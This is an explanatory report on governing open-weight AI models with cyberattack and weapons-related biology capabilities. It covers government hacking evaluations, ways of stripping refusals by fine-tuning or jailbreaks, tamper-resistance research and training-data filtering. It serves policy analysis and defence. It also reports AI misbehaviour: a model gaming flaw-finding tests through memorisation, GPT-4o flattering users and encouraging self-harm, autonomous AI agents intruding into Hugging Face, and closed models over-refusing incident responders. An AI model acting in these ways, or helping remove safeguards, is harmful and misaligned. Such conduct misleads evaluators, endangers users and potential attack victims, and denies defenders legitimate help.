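# Regulatory gaps for open-source AI models with weaponisable capabilities: what current frameworks do and do not cover

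## What does it mean to publish a model's weights, and whom could the law bind?

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have all published models this way, and researchers and companies around the world build on them. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the lag in attacking computer systems at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

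The developer of a closed model with weaponisable capabilities runs it on its own computers and can monitor and tighten the protections around it. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it wherever they like without those protections, and can also try to remove the safeguards built into the model itself. AI statutes, export controls, computer-crime law, licences and hosting sites' rules each apply to some part of the route from a developer's servers to an attacker's machine, but how much of that route they cover, and how well, is disputed.

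### Weights and the degrees of openness

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers. During training, software repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the target, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The final numbers are the weights. The code that runs them is short by comparison, and producing the weights is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who copies the weights gets the trained model without repeating that spending, but still needs hardware to run it, and the largest models need a lot.

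Developers give outsiders different degrees of access to their models. People can use a closed model only through an app or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The weights stay on machines run by the developer or an authorised host. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it a little further on examples the customer chooses, without giving them the weights. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights online.

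An open-source model is an open-weight model whose licence lets everyone use, study, modify and share it freely. Some definitions are stricter. The *Open Source AI Definition* 1.0 (2024) also requires the full training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It was published by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software.

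People often call any model with published weights "open source", although most don't fully meet the definition. Bengio and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama models come with a restrictive licence and without training code. OpenAI prefers the term "open-weight" on its help page for the gpt-oss models, even though their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found similarly permissive licences on 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

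These distinctions hardly matter to someone planning an attack, who needs only the weights to run and alter the model, but they matter legally. The Open Source Initiative's definition includes the freedom to modify a system "for any purpose, including to change its output", which covers training a model to stop refusing requests. A developer who publishes on those terms has agreed in advance to such training.

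### Why nobody can take a model back

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can reverse the release, because the developer cannot control the copies that others have saved. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional". The paper is partly an insider's account, since staff of Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes some of the strongest open-weight models, wrote it with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

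In April 2024, Microsoft researchers posted a model named WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* (2024).

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. The company acknowledged at launch, in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), that determined attackers could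 fine-tune the models for harm, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

Withdrawing a published model still makes copies harder to find, though it cannot eliminate them all. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute lists halting downloads as a way to slow a model's spread. Bengio and colleagues judge that removal from the main sites is a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, while motivated ones can still find a copy that someone has stored or rehosted.

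### Which protections travel with the file

A model can have two kinds of safeguards against misuse. Built-in safeguards are part of the weights. Developers create them through refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, or by leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model learns less of it. Service safeguards are run by whoever operates the model, and include filters on questions and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, identity checks and account bans. Developers of closed models generally use both kinds.

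Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses its service safeguards. It cannot see who is running the model, so it cannot monitor or ban them. It can release a filter with the weights, but Casper and colleagues observe that anyone who runs the model can trivially leave the filter out. Some people use an open-weight model through a company that runs it on its own servers, and that company can restore service safeguards such as filters. OpenAI told businesses that in some settings they would need extra protections to match those of its own products. Businesses will add them only if they choose to or a law requires it.

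Safeguards built into a model are published with its weights, but they may not last. Refusal training leaves the underlying ability largely in place, and someone with the weights can fine-tune the model on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. Filtering the training data leaves less ability to recover, although a user can still give the model the missing material. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can defeat any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make removal difficult. On that view, the strength of a built-in safeguard is measured by the time, skill, data and computing power needed to remove it.

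### Abilities that serve attackers and defenders alike

A weaponisable capability is an ability that could materially help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, or make or use a biological, chemical or other mass-casualty weapon. A model that recites a textbook does not provide material help, because it gives an attacker little they couldn't find in a library.

In cybersecurity, the clearest example is finding a flaw that a program's developers do not know about and writing code to exploit it. In biology, one example is troubleshooting, which means working out why a laboratory procedure failed. The UK AI Security Institute found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting and at drafting protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment.

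Security staff look for the same flaws to fix them. Bengio and colleagues mention Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that reportedly foiled attempts to exploit such a flaw in 2025. Scientists who develop vaccines and treatments also have to troubleshoot failed experiments. A developer cannot easily remove a model's harmful uses and keep the beneficial ones, because both draw on the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering training data could ever separate offensive hacking from defensive work.

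Refusals can therefore hinder defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder was an autonomous system of AI agents. The company's security team turned to AI to reconstruct the attack, but the closed American models it tried first refused much of the work. The company wrote that they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The team switched to a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, which helped it establish how the intruder had got in. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) treats the episode as evidence that guardrails can themselves create a security problem. However, this is one incident, reported by a company whose business is sharing open models, and a closed developer could respond by giving vetted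 defenders a less restricted version.

Publishing weights has many benefits beyond defence. An organisation with sensitive data can run an open-weight model on its own premises. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt one to their needs. Some safety research requires direct access to weights, including work by the UK AI Security Institute, and a user who holds the file can keep using the model even if the provider changes or retires it. These benefits are a reason to judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools and information. A model that only matches older published ones adds little risk. Bengio and colleagues caution that this measure is hard to apply in practice, and that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one.

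### Four people and one model

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws but trained to refuse requests for help with attacks. A stranger downloads the model, fine-tunes it to stop refusing and uploads the modified copy. A website hosts it. A fourth party downloads that copy and uses it to break into a hospital's network.

Tse and colleagues emphasise that the fourth person needs no skill at altering models. Fine-tuning the largest models takes expertise and substantial computing power, which most would-be attackers lack. But once one capable team has removed a model's safeguards and re-released it, ordinary users can run the altered version.

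| Actor | Part in the case | What a rule could demand, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains and publishes the model | Testing, filtered training data, delay, or no publication at all, before the weights go out |
| Modifier | Removes the refusals and shares the copy | To leave the safeguards alone, or to keep the altered copy private, after publication |
| Host | Distributes the copy, or runs it for others | Screening, takedowns, identity checks or filters, for as long as it hosts |
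| User | Applies the copy in an attack | To refrain from the attack, with punishment mostly after the harm |

The four roles are less clear-cut in practice. A "host" may be a site that stores files or a company that runs models for paying customers, and the company can see far more of what people do with the models. One person may both modify a model and use it. The four parties may also live in four different countries. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models often pass through many parties and jurisdictions, which makes it hard to determine who is responsible for a harm. Bengio and colleagues likewise find it unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes.

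Some people have legitimate reasons to remove a model's refusals. Researchers do it to measure the worst the model could do, and security teams may do it because the model keeps refusing their requests. A ban with no exceptions would apply to both groups.

When a law applies matters as much as which of the four actors it binds. A duty on the developer that begins only when something goes wrong comes too late for the copies already in circulation. A duty on the user doesn't need the developer's cooperation, but it can be enforced only if the police can find the user.

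### The claim, premise by premise

The main argument for restricting open-weight models, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarises it, is that publication lets malicious people remove safeguards by fine-tuning. A stronger claim brings in the law, and holds that the governance of open-source AI puts no meaningful barrier in their way. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. People can cheaply remove the safeguards in published weights.
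2. No rule in force effectively stops those who remove them or share the result.
3. So governance offers no meaningful barrier.

Premise (1) is a technical question that experiments can answer for a given model and safeguard. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects to basing policy on it because fine-tuning has also stripped safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model whose developer offered fine-tuning to customers. This shows that the premise also holds for some closed models, but it doesn't refute the premise for open ones. A provider that sells fine-tuning receives the training examples, can reject them, and can close the account afterwards, whereas nobody has that control over downloaded weights.

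Premise (2) is both legal and practical. A rule may stop no one because the modifier is anonymous, abroad or not worth suing. A rule that would directly affect few modifiers may still change what a large hosting site does, since the site is identifiable and has an office and lawyers.

The two premises also depend on each other. If a law made developers filter their training data or show that their safeguards resist tampering before they published a model, it would raise the cost that (1) describes as low. Premise (2) covers only people who remove safeguards or share the result, so it leaves out rules that bind the developer beforehand or the user afterwards. Such rules could prevent some attacks even if (2) were true.

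The conclusion that there is "no meaningful barrier" could mean that there is no barrier at all, which one enforceable rule against modifiers or hosts would refute. It could also mean that barriers exist but are too weak to matter, which depends on whom they are supposed to stop. A site that deletes modified copies may stop a casual user but only briefly delay an intelligence service. The answer may also differ by weapon. A cyberattacker can do a great deal with a model and a computer, whereas someone attempting a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and a place to work, and the law can restrict access to these without regulating weights.

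## How capable are published models at cyberattack and weapons-related biology?

In government tests in June 2026, the best open-weight model stalled about a third of the way through an attack on a simulated company network. By the end of the year, another open-weight model could complete attacks on better-protected simulated networks, a few months after closed models reached a similar level. The same government assessments contain much less information about biological and chemical weapons.

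### Seventy tasks and a simulated company

For its July estimate of the lag, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It first gave them 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as exploiting a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen are for a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and eight for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

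GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the leading closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI uses simulated networks to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, which short tasks don't show. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and works alone. It had ten runs, each limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

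In the network tests, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models at hacking. The headline figure of four to seven months therefore understates V4-Pro's lag on whole attacks. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few networks and cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

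The open-weight models were cheaper to run. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget can therefore make many more attempts with V4-Pro, which success rates per attempt don't reflect.

### Kimi K3 and the last step of an exploit

Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI shortly before its weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

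The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw. It must turn the flaw into the most powerful exploit it can, but doesn't have to find the flaw itself. Sixteen markers track its progress, from crashing the software, through reading and writing memory it should not reach, to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The score is the share of all markers the model reaches.

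This partial credit explains how Kimi K3 scored 32% without achieving arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws and had an average score of 76.2%. For an attacker who wants to take over a machine, Kimi K3's failure to achieve code execution matters more than its overall score. Differences of a few points mean little here, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later.

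The testers switched off the closed models' service safeguards to measure their full ability. The scores therefore don't compare what an ordinary user could get from each model, since the public versions of the closed models run with those safeguards on.

### GLM-5.3 and working exploits

On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained on practice tasks to find security flaws. The company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because it considered the model so capable. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark built on known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks.

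Outside testers also found a large improvement. CAISI's September 17 assessment ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploit code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, and restricted access to it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building exploits. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest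 in showing that a cheap, downloadable rival is dangerous. The Japanese and American assessments support its view that GLM-5.3 was a big step up, but the near-tie with Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic's own test.

In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Lee (2026) tested this ability outside a benchmark, on the Firefox browser. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, works in public, so a security fix can appear in the source code before users receive the update. Someone who reads the fix can work out the flaw and attack browsers that haven't been updated. Lee found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. As in ExploitBench, the model started with a patch and did not have to find the flaw itself.

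The ability to find flaws is harder to measure because a model may have memorised the code. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes tests by the security company Irregular, which planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original file can detect what the testers changed. Memorisation could also inflate scores on any benchmark of well-known flaws, including scores for closed models.

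Irregular also ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, moving between machines and repairing its own scripts when they failed. That was the best result for an open-weight model in Irregular's testing.

### Networks with some protection

In July, AISI said it could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in spring. Its next comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, suggests that they have. It compares Moonshot's newest model with an Anthropic model from June on three new networks with stronger security than "The Last Ones".

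*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports results on two networks. The first network ran antivirus software on every machine and had its weaker login methods switched off. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On the second, the models started outside the network with no passwords and only a vulnerable website to attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack once in ten attempts, and Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. Each successful Kimi run cost about $42.

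Nobody had planted a way into the third network, and a security review had found none. Neither model broke in, despite 12 attempts each, but OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra models did in every run they completed. In this test, the open-weight model could defeat a small network with ordinary protection and a known weakness, but not a well-secured one. With so few attempts, the narrow differences between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 could be due to chance.

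AISI did not test exploit development this time. This matters particularly for this model because Moonshot deliberately reduced its skill at writing exploits before release, as *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes. A model could match Mythos 5 at moving through a network with existing tools and still trail it at writing new attack code.

### How long is the lag?

Testers estimate how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding the closed model whose results it matches and counting the months between the two releases. In October, Barry used this method in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* with Epoch AI's index, which combines several benchmarks.

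| Open-weight model | Matching closed model or level | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, on short tasks | 5 months | UK AI Security Institute |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, on short tasks | 4 months | UK AI Security Institute |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5, on simulated networks | Just under 7 months | UK AI Security Institute |
| GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier on Epoch AI's index | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
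| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5, on simulated networks | About 4.5 months | Faisal |

The estimates are compatible because the lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. For example, Anthropic's exploit results put GLM-5.3 close to a model announced four months earlier, in April, while Epoch AI's broader index gives a longer lag. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, so it should score higher on tests of that skill than on an average of many tests.

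Open-weight models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. If closed models improve sharply, open-weight models reach the new level some months later, without the safeguards that providers apply to closed models. Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

The months in between are useful to defenders. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues say the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the software's owner fixes it and users install the fix. Lee's Firefox result shows that the last step can create an opening for attackers.

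### What a simulated network leaves out

The results probably overstate what the models could do against a well-run security team, which might notice an intruder and shut it out. "The Last Ones" had no defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms did not count against a model. The December networks added antivirus software, but had nobody responding to the attack and no cloud services. The results are a better guide to what the models could do against small organisations that have no security team.

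In other respects the tests may understate the threat. In July, AISI did not tune the open-weight models for their best performance. A criminal can also step in when a model gets stuck, choose easier targets and try thousands of them. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that no single task holds most cybercrime back, and that the larger change would come from a private AI agent that helps with many stages. On this view, a model that completes one attack in ten could still be valuable to a criminal who supervises it.

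Hardware limits private use to some extent. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, or weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, while Maier puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion and its successor at a similar size. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.3 takes up about 320 gigabytes and Kimi K3 nearly three terabytes, and running them requires additional memory. A criminal group could rent machines for either model, but few people could run them at home.

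None of these tests measures how well a model helps to prevent attacks. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old. This is the developer's own count, and it doesn't show how many have been fixed. The net effect on security depends on whether defenders patch vulnerabilities faster than attackers exploit them, which an attack benchmark cannot measure.

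### Biology and chemistry

The public evidence on these models is much thinner for biological weapons than for cyberattack. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 measures the model's ability in hacking, software, mathematics and general science, but not in tasks specific to biological weapons. Its one biology test uses sensitive questions and records whether the model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are right. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models, but its answers may have been wrong. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 covers only cyber abilities, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its July results.

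General science scores are indirect evidence of a model's capability in weapons-related biology. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 92.9% for Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, they scored 21.4% and 57.2%. The open-weight GLM-5.2 was therefore much closer to Mythos Preview on science questions than on exploit development. But both models score near the top of GPQA Diamond, which leaves little room for a difference to show, and a multiple-choice exam is weak evidence of whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work.

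OpenAI ran a more direct test before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its staff fine-tuned the model to be as useful as possible for biological threats, as an attacker might, then tested it. According to the model card, the fine-tuned model stayed below the level at which OpenAI thinks a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, and existing open-weight models scored nearly as well on most of the tests. However, OpenAI was judging its own release, and open-weight models have improved a great deal in the 16 months since. The tests were also mostly about biology, so they are even weaker evidence about chemical weapons.

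Specialised biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists often publish their weights. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used Evo, a family of open DNA models, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Such viruses do not infect people, and Evo's developers had left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of its original training data. Still, the experiment shows that an open model can help design a functioning virus when experts choose the starting point and test the results in a laboratory.

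The research organisations RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 leading biological AI tools in 2025. They placed 13 in their category of greatest concern, and most of these were fully open. The ratings are expert judgements of how someone could misuse the tools, not results of trials with attackers or novices.

Besides materials and equipment, an attacker needs the skill to carry out the laboratory work, produce enough of the agent and deliver it. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial to test how much AI helps with laboratory work. It gave 153 novices a series of tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. Some could use language models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. The AI group did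 somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though the differences could be due to chance. The trial is evidence against a large effect from mid-2025 models, but it cannot establish how much late-2026 models would help.

### Recorded misuse

Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, documented an attack that used an open-weight model in July 2025. Hackers had sent government officials malware called LAMEHUG, which used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, through Hugging Face's online service, to generate commands. The commands collected information about the victim's computer and copied documents. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group associated with Russian military intelligence. The model's contribution was modest, since a competent programmer could have written the commands in advance.

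The stronger open-weight models of 2026 have prompted more warnings than documented attacks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that when GLM-5.2 came out, security researchers worried it would make advanced hacking cheaper and easier to obtain. According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whose argument Blanco summarises, no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

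It counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and attacks with open-weight models are harder to trace. Anthropic could document the AI-run criminal and espionage campaigns that Saxe cites because they involved Claude, which Anthropic runs on its own service. Investigators could identify the model behind LAMEHUG because the malware contained the model's name and called a hosted copy.

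## Do a model's safeguards survive once its weights are public?

Government testers got their attack results from GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro without removing any safeguards, because the models rarely refused. Premise (1), that people can cheaply remove the safeguards in published weights, holds for refusal training, but the open-weight models that are best at hacking have few refusals to remove. In biology, experiments suggest that a safeguard can last longer if the developer keeps dangerous material out of the training data.

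### Why refusals are shallow

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. Refusal training comes later and is far shorter. The developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusts the weights until the model is likely to refuse. This changes whether the model answers but doesn't require it to lose what it learned about toxins or software flaws, so that knowledge stays in the weights.

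Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, which creates the illusion that the abilities themselves have changed. A little more training on a related task brings the hidden abilities back. Removing refusals therefore only requires reversing a small, recent change, without teaching the model anything about weapons, so it costs far less than training the model did.

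A user of a closed model can normally change only the text they send to it. Someone who holds the weights can also retrain the model or alter its internal calculations while it runs. They can keep trying in private until they get past the safeguards.

### Altered copies in circulation

In May 2026, the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested altered versions of models from Meta and Google. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times report, describes how the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in minutes, using free software and no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a toxin. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading a poisonous gas indoors and wrote code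 for stealing credit card details.

The software's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, and that users had downloaded these 13 million times. The creator also claimed to have removed Gemma 4's safeguards within hours of its release. Google did not dispute that this was possible, and called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

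The tests are good evidence that refusals are easy to remove, but weaker evidence of danger. They showed that the altered models answered, but not whether the answers were correct or would help an attacker. The lethal dose of a well-known toxin is in reference books, so that answer adds almost no risk. The download figures come from someone promoting the software, and they don't show how many people were involved or what they wanted. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, is also small by the standards of late 2026. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many, so the time and equipment that were enough to alter Llama 3.3 are a poor guide to what Kimi K3 would require.

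### What government testers met

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the model's built-in safeguards unchanged. It first sent 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, on subjects such as sabotage and evading security software. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

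CAISI then gave the model ten exploit-development tasks that did not mention a malicious purpose, and the model refused none of them. Its refusals evidently depended more on the stated purpose than on the task. This is reasonable in that a defender checking whether a flaw is serious might make the same request, but it also means that the safeguards do little against an attacker who doesn't state a motive.

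GLM-5.2 was less cautious on sensitive biology questions than the American models, but it answered them less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it only prompted the model and anyone with the weights can do more than prompt it.

British testers met even less resistance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July that safeguards had barely impeded its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by trying again. A joint assessment by AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. The pattern had not changed by December. According to Faisal, AISI ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, and the model did not refuse any task on the simulated networks.

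A simulated network resembles an authorised security exercise, and a model that helps with such an exercise might still refuse an openly criminal request, as GLM-5.2 usually did. But criminals have no reason to reveal their intent, so the simulated tasks are probably closer than open requests to how they would use a model.

Z.ai advertised more protection for GLM-5.3. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, the company added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only that training is part of the weights. In tests by Anthropic, a competitor, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in roughly two thirds to all of their attempts. The techniques never got past the safeguards of safeguarded Claude models.

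A ban on removing safeguards would not apply to someone who develops exploits with an unmodified copy of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Only rules on the developer, the host or the attack itself could apply.

### Training a model to resist tampering

In 2024, several research groups tried to build safeguards that would survive fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues simulated an attacker who repeatedly fine-tuned a model towards harmful behaviour, and they adjusted the model's weights to make these attacks less effective.

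Zou and colleagues developed circuit breaking, which targets the model's internal activity, the patterns of numbers it computes as it processes text. The method trains the model so that harmful text produces a pattern unrelated to the one it used to produce, while it processes harmless text as before. If it works, the model can no longer use what it knows about the harmful subject. Sheshadri and colleagues modestly improved resistance by adding a step in which they disturbed the internal activity to provoke harmful output and trained the model not to produce it.

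O'Brien and colleagues report that two other groups later found that the method of Tamirisa and colleagues held up poorly against real fine-tuning attacks. It also made the models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks, so a developer competing for users would be reluctant to use it. Circuit breaking performed best in one comparison, but attackers could consistently undo all existing methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often far fewer. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute concluded that training on a small set of examples could undo current methods in minutes.

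One likely reason is that these methods start with a model that already has the knowledge and try to make it inaccessible, as refusal training does. They are also hard to test, because a defence may withstand every attack its designers try and still fail against one they did not think of. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still considered it difficult to evaluate reliably how robust such safeguards are.

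### Leaving dangerous material out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop models from acquiring the knowledge at all. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. The baseline model was trained on all of the text, but for the others the researchers first filtered out biology documents that could be relevant to weapons.

The filter's first stage searched every document for specialist terms, using a list that an AI model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on relevant biology. More than 90% of the training documents passed this check. In the second stage, a small AI classifier assessed the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data. This stage added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, so the extra computation is not a serious objection to filtering of this kind.

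The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text and 9% of the text used in a final, more specialised phase. A milder version used the classifier in that final phase and replaced only about 5% of the documents. Both versions deliberately removed too much, so they also discarded some legitimate biology.

The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and the genetic engineering of viruses. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge close to weapons work. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but matched the baseline on unrelated tests.

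The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as protections added after training could withstand. An attacker can undo refusal training by reversing a small change to the model, but has to teach a filtered model the knowledge that was left out of its training data.

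The UK AI Security Institute rates training data curation and audits that give outsiders full access as the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models. Several of its staff worked on the paper, so its judgement is not independent of the experiment.

This result may not hold for longer attacks or larger models. An attack with 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text the models processed in their original training, and a well-funded group with enough relevant material could train for longer. Kimi K3 also has about 400 times as many parameters as the models tested. The researchers trained those models only until the baseline answered half of the public test questions correctly, when guessing would get a quarter right. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science, which this experiment could not detect.

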